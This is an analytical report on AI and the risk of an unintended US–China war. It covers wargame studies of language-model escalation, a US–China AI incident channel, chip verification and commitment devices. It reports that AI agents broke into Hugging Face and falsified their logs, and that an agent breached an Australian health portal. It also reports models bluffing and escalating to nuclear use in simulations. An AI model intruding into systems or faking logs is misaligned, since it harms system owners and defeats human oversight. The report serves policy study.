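In 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out computer tasks on their own, entered outside systems without permission. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to cover their tracks with false log entries. The Australian government later blamed an OpenAI agent for a break-in at one of its portals for health data.

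Australia is an American ally. If the portal had belonged to China's government, investigators in Beijing would have found American software inside a state system, possibly with signs of an attempt to hide its activity, and this would have looked much like spying. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

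Governments often find foreign hackers in their networks, and they don't go to war over it. To start a war, an accident would probably have to hit something far more sensitive than a health portal, such as the systems that control nuclear weapons, while both sides already feared an attack. In the warning-system example, the false alarm was believable mostly because of the crisis. Likewise, Beijing might treat an intrusion as a nuisance in a calm year but as preparation for a strike during a blockade of Taiwan.

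Liao says that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could trigger a war, which is a gap in the argument. The incidents show that agents can break into systems that nobody directed them to, but no government has yet mistaken such a break-in for an act of war.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied how language models might behave in a crisis by having them play national leaders. In the best-known early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. These models are long out of date, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Eight imaginary countries, all run by the same model, chose among 27 actions over 14 simulated days. The actions ranged from peace talks to nuclear strikes, and the researchers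 gave more severe actions higher escalation scores. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and even when the game began without a conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne ran simulations in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, a model announced what it would do and then chose what to do, so it could bluff. Its options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

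At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, the players threatened strategic nuclear strikes, the kind that destroy cities. All-out nuclear war was rare. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply, and no model ever gave in or withdrew, though models did sometimes reduce the violence.

Two features of Payne's games bear directly on unintended war. Random accidents made some actions more severe than the model had chosen, and the opponent saw only the result. Some games also had deadlines. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached.

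In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, five scenarios in which it led a nuclear-armed power and had to rate its willingness to order an invasion from 0 to 100. He set each of seven facts, such as the expected number of deaths, to either a high or a low value, which made 128 versions of each scenario. He ran each of the 640 versions 100 times.

| Scenario | Average score | Answers above 50 |
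|---|---|---|
| Attack on a country that may be rebuilding weapons of mass destruction | 32.7 | 18.0% |
| Air campaign to protect civilians in an uprising | 35.5 | 20.1% |
| Invasion of a neighbour moving closer to a rival alliance | 32.7 | 18.9% |
| Invasion of a self-governing island that the country claims | 30.4 | 14.8% |
| Defence of such an island against another great power | 43.4 | 32.2% |

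Strong public support at home added about 26 points to the score, and a good chance of quick victory added about 23. If these effects add up, moving both from low to high raises the average from about 11 to about 59. The downsides of war had smaller effects. International condemnation lowered the score by almost 10 points, and civilian deaths had the smallest effect of all. A closing window of opportunity, the motive for preventive war, had a clear effect of its own only in the scenarios about suspected weapons and the claimed island.

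Chupilkin repeated the test on four other models and found that support at home and the chance of victory mattered most in nearly all of them. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which became less willing to invade when victory was likely. Average scores ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o changed the average more than changing any of the seven facts did.

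### What these games can show

Payne's game, in which 95% of crises go nuclear, is a poor guide to how often real crises would. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several crises at least as tense as those in the game. A real leader who orders a nuclear strike might lose family, country and life, and would be blamed by any survivors, while a model that orders one in a game loses nothing. The models also weren't acting as advisers, whose mistakes lead to war only if a government acts on them.

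The wording of the instructions also shapes the results. Chupilkin ended every scenario with the same question about an invasion of "Country B". In the scenario with the highest scores, Country B is the partner that has asked for help, so it is hard to tell what the model was agreeing to. The model also had no way to negotiate, since it could only answer with a number. Payne found that adding a deadline turned a cautious player into an aggressive one.

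Comparing models with people in the same wargame partly addresses the lack of real stakes, because the people risk nothing either. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts, playing in teams, with those of OpenAI language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their answers depended on the model and on how the researchers set up the task. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. When the models simulated team discussions, the imaginary players agreed with one another far too easily.

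That last result worries me more than the nuclear strikes in Payne's games. A good crisis team needs someone to object, and a government that used a model to test its plans might mistake the model's agreement for scrutiny. All these experiments are weak evidence about the chance of war, but they give a good reason not to assume that a model will be cautious, and they suggest that small changes in a briefing could change its advice. Developers may be able to train models to behave differently.

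### How AI could make a crisis safer

People make terrible mistakes in crises even without AI. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew were in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and some of them reported that the plane was diving towards them, although the ship's computer system correctly showed it climbing. In this case, trusting the computer more would have saved the passengers.

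Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why advanced AI might reduce conflict. It could supply better information, help monitor arms control agreements, and be less prone to the emotions and mental limits that distort human decisions. Better information would help with the problem of private information, one of Fearon's two causes of war.

AI could also give leaders more time. If a system analyses radar data in one minute and human analysts need ten, the president gains nine minutes to think. This works only if the government uses those minutes to check and consult rather than to strike sooner. Rivals may find this hard if each fears the other will strike sooner.

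Whether AI makes unintended war more or less likely overall is therefore uncertain. To roughly calculate the risk added by AI errors, the funder would need to estimate three probabilities. For example, if there is a 40% chance of a serious military crisis between the United States and China by the end of 2034, a 10% chance that an AI error influences decisions in it, and a 10% chance that the error tips the crisis into war, the added risk is 0.4%. That is a little under 3% of the 15% chance that Metaculus forecasters gave for a war before 2035.

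Suppose that human misjudgement accounts for 4 of those 15 percentage points, and that AI prevents a tenth of it. That 0.4-point reduction cancels the 0.4 points of risk that AI adds, so the overall risk is unchanged. The funder could still count all of that added risk as a target for research, because making AI systems safer in a crisis wouldn't take away the benefit of better intelligence.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

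In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The agreement addresses the deadliest kind of delegation but not bad advice, since a president who acted on a mistaken AI warning would still be complying with it.

The two governments went further in September 2026, when they held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue, which covers risks and benefits, and to set up a separate communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House fact sheet quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)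 describe much the same deal, except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence".

The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. A working group on these communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* describes a later meeting on how ships and aircraft should behave when they encounter each other. After a collision near Taiwan, these older military contacts may be more useful than the AI channel.

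After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions, which is much broader than the 2024 nuclear promise. But VOA notes that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. In its account, China said only that AI should be kept under human control and did not mention limits on weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. A commander might approve an entire campaign once or confirm every strike. An officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's choice of target may contribute very little to the decision.

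On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date for the next round of the AI dialogue. No public account of that round seems to have appeared by early December.

### What the incident channel still lacks

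The September announcement gave no date for opening the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Bessent had said only that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models.

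Experts who spoke to VOA had different ideas about what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an AI agent breached a health data portal in China, as one did in Australia, the breach would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A low threshold could give officials too many minor reports to handle, but with a high one they might not use the channel until an incident had already caused alarm.

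A government also can't report incidents it doesn't know about. Triolo said both countries would first need rules requiring big AI companies to tell their own governments about serious incidents. The United States has taken a small step in that direction. On 3 December six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to announce by the end of the month how they would monitor their models for unexpected access to digital systems, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. However, the agreement covers the companies' internal controls and doesn't require them to report incidents to the government.

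Even a well-run channel has to carry messages that the other side can believe. Suppose Beijing thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental, and Washington says it was an accident. An innocent government would certainly send that message, and a guilty one might send it nine times out of ten, so Beijing's estimate that the attack was deliberate falls only from 50% to 47%. If Washington also supplies records that a guilty government could fake only one time in ten, the estimate falls to 8%. Each side could also learn how far to trust the other's reports from regular exchanges about small incidents. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify their logs. If that happened in a crisis, Washington would have to find out what its own companies' software had done before it could prove anything to Beijing.

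## Technical means for making promises between rivals credible

Records of what an AI agent did can help explain an accident. Preventing a war that starts from fear of a rival's AI is harder, because a government has to convince its rival of what it will do years from now, when it may be much stronger. Technical research could help with this commitment problem in two ways. Some tools would let a state prove what it is doing with its AI now, so that nobody builds up a dangerous lead in secret. Others would let a state limit its own future actions, so that it couldn't exploit a lead if it had one.

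### What makes a promise of restraint believable

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't threaten their survival even if its AI made that easy. They call this strategy restraint. Restraint leaves the American lead in place, so only the promise can reassure rivals.

Two kinds of measure might make a promise between rivals credible. A costly signal is a sacrifice that reveals a government's intentions or changes what it would gain by breaking its word. A foreclosure guarantee makes the action a rival fears nearly impossible, for example because every American AI system would refuse to help design the necessary weapons.

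A simplified version of their model shows why most costly signals fail. The US government is either restrained, and would gain nothing from dominating China, or aggressive, and values domination at 50. China can't tell which. A preventive war would set either kind of government back by 10. Suppose the US can make a gesture of goodwill that sets it back by 9. A restrained government would make the gesture to avoid war, since 9 is less than 10. An aggressive one would make it too, because it expects to dominate China later and come out 41 ahead. Since both would make the same gesture, China can't use it to tell them apart.

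Suppose Washington instead accepts a penalty of 60 that applies only if it breaks its promise. An aggressive government would end up with 50 − 60 = −10 by exploiting its lead and 0 by holding back, so it holds back. Beijing therefore no longer needs to know which kind of government it faces. Patell and Guest call this tying hands, and it works only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination. The usual example is a public promise, because a leader who breaks one loses some reputation.

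AI makes such penalties less reliable. A country that AI has made far richer and stronger may hardly notice a fine that would hurt it today, and other states may no longer be able to punish it. In the example, if the value of domination rises from 50 to 500, a penalty of 60 is no longer enough to deter a country from seeking it.

Even a president who sincerely means to hold back may lose the next election, or change their mind once domination is within reach. A rival therefore has to believe that the penalty would still bind a later government that never agreed to it.

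### From written rules to weapons that lock themselves

The simplest proposal, from Patell and Guest, is to add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the model specifications that AI developers already write to set out how their systems should behave. A developer could add the words tomorrow, but training doesn't reliably make a model obey them. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also remove its refusals cheaply, and the Chinese government would probably assume that the Pentagon could get those weights.

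Limits built into the hardware would be harder to remove. Special chips could block the training of models with certain dangerous abilities, but the technology might take several years to develop. A model with no obvious military skills could also speed up research in general, including some that might lead to weapons.

Other measures need no new technology. The United States could appoint officials known for caution, restrict access to AI systems without safeguards, or give Congress more say over a first strike. A 2014 bill on war powers, however, might not have covered a one-day attack by autonomous systems, because it defined a significant conflict as one that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. New rules for secret AI weapons could backfire by persuading a rival that such weapons were on the way.

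The remaining three proposals are speculative. One is escrow, in which a neutral party holds something valuable that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. Escrow has little precedent as a way to show restraint. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States put many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But it's unclear how many chips would be enough, and a country strong enough to dominate its rivals might be able to take the chips back by force.

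An active shield is a weapon that works only in defence. A simple version might be a missile that disables itself if it crosses a certain border. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised use, but those locks constrain individuals rather than the whole military. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack is much harder to build because it has to recognise an attack. Its owner could try to fool it into firing first, and an enemy could try to keep it locked during a real attack. Rivals would also need to know that the United States had no large stock of ordinary weapons.

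Automatic degradation would lock or destroy important American assets, such as military data centres, if sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a diplomatic equivalent, under which United Nations sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to stop them. A false alarm from the military sensors could disable the defences of a country that had done nothing wrong.

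Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of these three today, and don't claim that restraint is the best way to prevent war.

### How states could check one another's AI

Both sides could instead agree to limit AI development so that neither gains a decisive lead. They would then need a way to check compliance. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and inspectors can look for those chips.

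Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job in two. Inspectors have to confirm that a state used its chips as it declared, and that it isn't using others it didn't declare, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. They describe six ways to gather evidence:

- security features inside the chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
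- sensors that measure things like power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explore a device that would put a second processor, the guarantee processor, in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. While the chip trained a model, this processor would count the calculations and record a digital fingerprint of the data. It would then sign the record cryptographically, so inspectors could compare it with what the developer declared without seeing the data or the model. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys.

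Each side would also have to trust the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take apart a random sample of perhaps one in 1,000. If a government had tampered with n devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 63% for 1,000 devices but only about 10% for 100. Secretly training a large model would take many compromised chips, so the sample might well reveal it. Stealing a finished model might take only one, and the sample would almost certainly miss that.

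Deciding what the two governments should promise is harder. A balance-of-power guarantee would keep either side from getting far ahead, perhaps by capping the computing power each side uses. A sovereignty guarantee would let one side get ahead if it promised not to threaten the other's independence or nuclear deterrent. The leader would prefer a sovereignty guarantee because it could keep most of the benefits of its lead. The other side has good reason to insist on a balance of power while it is still strong enough to do so, since nobody can list in advance all the inventions that might threaten its deterrent.

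### When an agreement would hold

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to ask whether two rivals would keep such an agreement. Each can cooperate or defect by secretly breaking the rules. Once the other side discovers a violation, it abandons the agreement too, and both race. The game has four quantities:

- U(C) is the value of keeping the agreement, set at 1;
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe;
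- P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI;
- P(W|D) is the chance that the first side to defect wins the race, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. A side that defects first gets U(W) only if the race avoids catastrophe and it then wins, so it can expect

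U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D)

The agreement is stable if this is less than 1, the value of cooperating. Dividing both sides by the first two terms gives

P(W|D) < 1 / [U(W) × (1 − P(doom))]

Aarne and Petrie assume that U(W) is at most 1.5 and P(doom) at least 0.1. At those limits the right-hand side is 1 / (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74. A lower U(W) or a higher P(doom) raises it, so under their assumptions the agreement holds whenever the first defector has less than a 74% chance of winning. Quick detection would keep that chance close to 50%, because the other side could start racing almost at once.

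A high enough P(doom) would make the agreement stable even if the defector were certain to win. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1 / U(W), but their own condition implies 1 − 1 / U(W), which is one third when U(W) is 1.5.

They set U(W) at 1.5 as a compromise between governments that care little about further gains and governments that value territory and resources in proportion to their amount, for which U(W) might be 2 to 10. For P(doom), they start from a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and argue that the risk would be higher without coordination. Changing U(W) while keeping P(doom) at 0.1 has a large effect.

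| Value of winning, U(W) | Agreement holds if the defector's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | any value |
| 1.5 | 74% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 2.5 | 44% |
| 5 | 22% |

With P(doom) at 0.1, better detection can save the agreement only if U(W) is between about 1.1 and 2.2. Below that range, neither side would defect even if sure to win. Above it, a 50% chance of winning makes defection worthwhile, so even instant detection wouldn't help. If U(W) is 2.5, for example, P(doom) would have to be above 0.2 for fast detection to save the agreement.

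Agreements are probably less stable than the game suggests, because losing the race is worth no more in it than a nuclear war. If losing were worth 0.3, an agreement would hold only if the defector's chance of winning stayed below 68%, rather than 74%. A government that is already well ahead might also refuse to sign. With an 80% chance of winning, it could expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, so its rival would have to offer it slightly more than an equal deal.

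Neither side can attack in this game. A stable agreement would remove the reason for a preventive war by keeping the balance of power steady. Inspections without limits might encourage one by proving to China that the United States was about to take a decisive lead.

Aarne and Petrie also compare devices that only report violations with devices that block them. They think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, provided it dealt with the underlying risks. Blocking seems safer because neither side can simply decide to break the rules, but if one government found a flaw that let it unlock its own chips, it could build a large lead while its rival's chips stayed restricted.

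### How ready the tools are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring AI hardware or enforcing rules on it. The mechanisms that would be most useful for a treaty tend to be the least developed.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | visits to data centres; measuring power use to find large clusters |
| Needs engineering | checking a chip's location with software; a register of advanced chips |
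| Needs research | counting calculations on the chip; proving how a developer trained a model; off-switches in chips |
| Speculative | training runs that start only after several governments approve them |

The security features in Nvidia's H100 chip are a starting point, but they were not ready to cover the many linked chips that train a large model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, so both governments might not need to trust the same processor.

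Hidden chips are the biggest gap in verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that, as the number of chips needed to break the rules falls, finding undeclared data centres is the first verification task to become infeasible. Satellites can reliably spot a facility that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI had traced almost 80% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but had located facilities holding only 15% of them. It looked only for large sites.

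Even a perfect count of chips wouldn't show whether a model was dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which inspectors can check with physical measurements that other experts can repeat. Researchers can't yet look inside an AI model and find evidence of its risks that all experts would accept.

### Secrets, political will and time

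Governments may refuse inspections because inspectors could learn secrets, and a register of data centres might give an enemy a list of targets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme would prove compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets, and Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could do this. The guarantee processor is meant to do so by reporting only facts that the agreement covers. Still, Ansari thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible, so governments would have to accept some exposure.

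Rival governments may not want limits at all. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that American and Chinese lawmakers both seemed to be retreating from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that substantial political will is necessary, but argues that good verification could encourage governments to make agreements. Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can verify it. This is plausible if both governments want limits but distrust each other. A government that thinks it can win the race safely won't accept limits just because verification improves.

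The tools could also come too late. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that count their own calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that getting enough of them into use would take another four years. If companies began in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, and developers may need fewer of them to train a dangerous model.

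*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes starting with export controls. A trusted server could, for example, send a chip a message and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Inspectors can also visit data centres and interview staff without waiting for new chips. These methods couldn't support a strict treaty alone, but they are good evidence against the claim that nothing useful can be ready in time.

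### Promises and threats

A tool that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. Rendall and colleagues note that very advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments, which would create opportunities for both cooperation and coercive diplomacy.

Suppose Beijing threatens to cut off power to American cities unless Washington stops selling arms to Taiwan. Washington may not believe the threat, since American retaliation would hurt China badly. Now suppose Beijing hands the attack over to software that will launch it on a fixed date unless the sales stop, and proves that nobody in China can switch the software off. Washington has much more reason to give in. But if Washington has bound itself in the same way never to give in, the attack goes ahead even though neither government wants it.

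Patell and Guest also warn that once the United States can make binding promises, its rivals could pressure it into promises it shouldn't make. They suggest that researchers focus on tools for reasonable commitments, such as respecting sovereignty. That advice supports locks that keep missiles from crossing a border, since these can only prevent attacks, but not software that carries out any action its owner chooses under any condition.

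Verification tools that only report what chips have done are less risky than devices that enforce rules. They provide evidence but can't be used to punish anyone, and a government can still refuse to share their reports. With enforcement devices, Aarne and Petrie describe how a government that had secretly removed the controls from its own chips could shut down everyone else's chips by blocking a necessary software update. They suggest letting other governments extend the life of the old software, though this could help cheats avoid new rules.

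The objection is therefore serious for general-purpose commitment tools and much weaker for inspection. It applies to the university team in our example, which wants to study promises that AI agents can check, because an agent could use the same protocol to make a threat. The funder should ask the team how its design would favour promises over threats.

### How much of this belongs to cooperative AI

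Most of the work that could make promises between states credible belongs to fields other than cooperative AI. Hardware security covers guarantee processors, tamper-proof cases and secure chips. AI governance, the field of Patell and Guest's institutes, covers inspection rules, limits on a president's war powers and treaty design. Making a model follow its specification is a problem for AI safety research in general.

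The $10 million call from the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners covers commitment protocols for AI agents, but chip security and arms control inspections are not among its four areas. The funders overlap, since ARIA, one of the partners, also commissioned Aarne and Petrie's report. However, a grant from ARIA for secure chips doesn't show that a grant for agent protocols would prevent a war.

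Cooperative AI research could still help by studying which commitments make conflict less likely, how to stop them from working equally well as threats, and how AI agents should act when they negotiate for governments. But a promise between two agents doesn't bind the states that own them. Either government could switch its agent off and ignore the deal, unless hardware, laws or outside penalties prevented it.

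In the earlier rough estimate, fear of a rival's AI accounted for about 7% of the risk of a US–China war before 2035. If a complete set of tools could halve that part, it would cut the total war risk by 3.5%. If cooperative AI were responsible for a tenth of that cut, it would reduce the war risk by 0.35%. Both the half and the tenth are guesses, and the tenth may be generous, because what is still missing is mostly secure hardware, ways to find hidden chips, and governments willing to accept limits.

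## Research on how AI agents negotiate, threaten and escalate

Cooperative AI research mainly studies how AI agents treat one another and how developers could get them to bargain better and fight less, while other fields build most of the tools for credible promises. Four lines of cooperative AI research might lower the chance of a US–China war: measuring how readily models threaten and escalate, training them to show restraint and recognise fair deals, building tools for human negotiators, and finding ways to bargain that limit the damage from failed threats.

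### Measuring how readily models threaten and escalate

If a defence ministry knew that a model gave reckless advice, it could change the model's instructions, keep it out of crisis planning or replace it. Measuring recklessness could therefore help prevent a war, but only if officials see the results, trust them and act on them.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios about nuclear escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in all.

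In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats, and strikes made up less than 2% of every model's answers. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% they included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. A staff officer who asked only once wouldn't know that a second try might have produced the opposite recommendation.

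Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended a nuclear strike, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The format may partly explain these refusals, since it offered only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate". When the researchers reran a few arms control prompts with "none of the above" as an extra choice, the models picked it 14 times out of 24, and all 14 answers proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

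A test for nuclear escalation alone can also miss quieter forms of pressure. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a simulated dispute over Greenland in which models became more coercive when the scenario presented the island as a current opportunity to acquire territory. One model chose coercive actions while citing international norms in its reasoning, which a check for false statements wouldn't catch.

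The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, 639,830 Swedish kronor (roughly $65,000) for 2025 and 2026 to develop measures of AI systems' ability to coerce. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which Hatz co-wrote, found that coercion between AI agents had smaller and less consistent effects than deception. A defence ministry can learn little from this result because the agents mostly did office work such as reviewing documents.

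The biggest gap is that Jensen and colleagues didn't put their scenarios to human experts, so nobody can say whether a rate of 8% or 23% is reckless. They also tested plain models, while a ministry would add its own instructions, documents and tools, which might change how the models behave. And a multiple-choice test can't show whether a model's advice would change an official's decision.

### Training for restraint and fair deals

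Training could lower the risk of war more directly. If a government used a model trained not to recommend an attack when the evidence is weak, the model's advice in a crisis would be less likely to push leaders towards war.

Simple changes can make a model escalate much less. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the wargame of Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral 7B. An added instruction of fewer than 50 words to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut the model's average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks. Making the model's answers less random cut the score by 48%.

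Elbaum and Panter tested one small model, with ten runs of each version, which is too little to support their conclusion that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their scores also don't measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave away everything it was defending could have scored very well. The result still matters to our funder, because if an official can get much of the benefit by adding a sentence to the instructions, a research grant has less to add, although another official can delete that sentence just as easily.

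Teaching a model to make fair deals is harder, because ordinary training tends to make it greedy. In reinforcement learning, a model learns to repeat whatever earned it a high reward. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several models this way in three two-player games, with each model pursuing only its own reward, and the models became greedy in all three.

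In one of the games, players score less over time if both are greedy than if both are generous. Suppose two players divide ten hats, which are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. If both claim all ten, the rules give them five each, so they score 50 and 5. If the player who values the hats less lets the other have them all, the scores are 100 and 0. Over two rounds in which the players swap roles, each scores 55 if both are greedy and 100 if both are generous. But a player who claims everything in both rounds against a generous partner scores 100 + 5 = 105, so each has a reason to cheat.

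Piche and colleagues used a method called Advantage Alignment to teach reciprocity. An action's "advantage" is how much better it turned out than the player expected. Leaving out some details, the method trains a player on

A₁ + w × H × A₂

where A₁ is the player's own advantage from an action, A₂ is its partner's advantage, H is a running total of how well the player has done lately, with recent rounds counting most, and w is a weight. Suppose an action costs the player 1 and gives its partner 3, and w is 0.5. If the player has been doing well, with H at 2, the total is −1 + 3 = 2, and training encourages the generous action. If its partner has been exploiting it and H is −2, the total is −1 − 3 = −4, and training discourages it.

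Models trained this way earned higher joint scores than the greedy ones and still resisted exploitation. But the games had two players and simple rewards, and the method needs to know both players' rewards during training. Nobody could specify Beijing's true rewards in a Taiwan crisis. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) addresses the harder problem of an agent that learns only from its own reward. It is still unclear whether behavior learned in games with hats and coins would carry over to such a crisis.

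The Foundation has also given Mia Taylor of the Center on Long-Term Risk £74,344 to study how models pick up goals that concern other agents, such as spite. A spiteful agent would accept losses to make its rival worse off. Spite between states would remove the shared interest in avoiding war that every peaceful bargain depends on.

### Help for human negotiators

A mediator could use AI to read thousands of pages of case files, work out what each side can't give up and suggest a deal nobody had thought of. If both sides accepted it, the dispute might never become a war. This research doesn't require any government to hand decisions over to a machine.

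The published evidence comes mainly from humanitarian work, where negotiators try to get aid through territory held by armed groups. *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (2024) reports interviews with 13 experienced negotiators and a trial of ChatGPT versions of three standard planning tools on two real cases. The negotiators wanted help analysing cases and finding ideas, but worried about confidentiality and bias. *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do* (2024) adds that negotiators already check information with one another, which makes a model's mistakes tolerable, and that they didn't want a model to negotiate for them.

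The Foundation gave a Harvard project led by Finale Doshi-Velez $213,707 for 2024 to 2027 to extend this work. The project uses reinforcement learning to find strategies for building coalitions over several rounds of talks, and language models to extract the important facts from case files. The team plans to test the two together with ordinary users in invented scenarios and with teams of frontline negotiators. The test with negotiators is worth waiting for because interviews can show that people like a tool, but not that it helps them reach better agreements.

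AI tools for negotiators would probably help less in a dispute between the United States and China over Taiwan. American and Chinese diplomats have large staffs to read files for them, and they can't paste secret cables into a commercial chatbot. More importantly, the hardest disputes between the two countries don't persist for lack of ideas, and a tool that suggests a good compromise doesn't solve the commitment problem if neither side trusts the other to honour it. Such tools might help more in smaller conflicts, and that could still reduce extinction risk if it kept the great powers from being drawn in on opposite sides.

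### Making failed threats less destructive

A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to an AI agent so that anyone who threatens the agent will target something harmless. It is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone.

Suppose AI agents negotiate for Beijing and Washington. Beijing's agent threatens a cyberattack on American power stations unless Washington drops a tariff worth 10 to each side. The attack would cost Beijing 2 and Washington 50. Washington gives its agent the surrogate goal of caring about Beijing burning 2 of its own money exactly as much as about the cyberattack. Beijing can then threaten to burn the money instead.

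| Outcome | Beijing | Washington, ordinary threat | Washington, surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington gives in | +10 | −10 | −10 |
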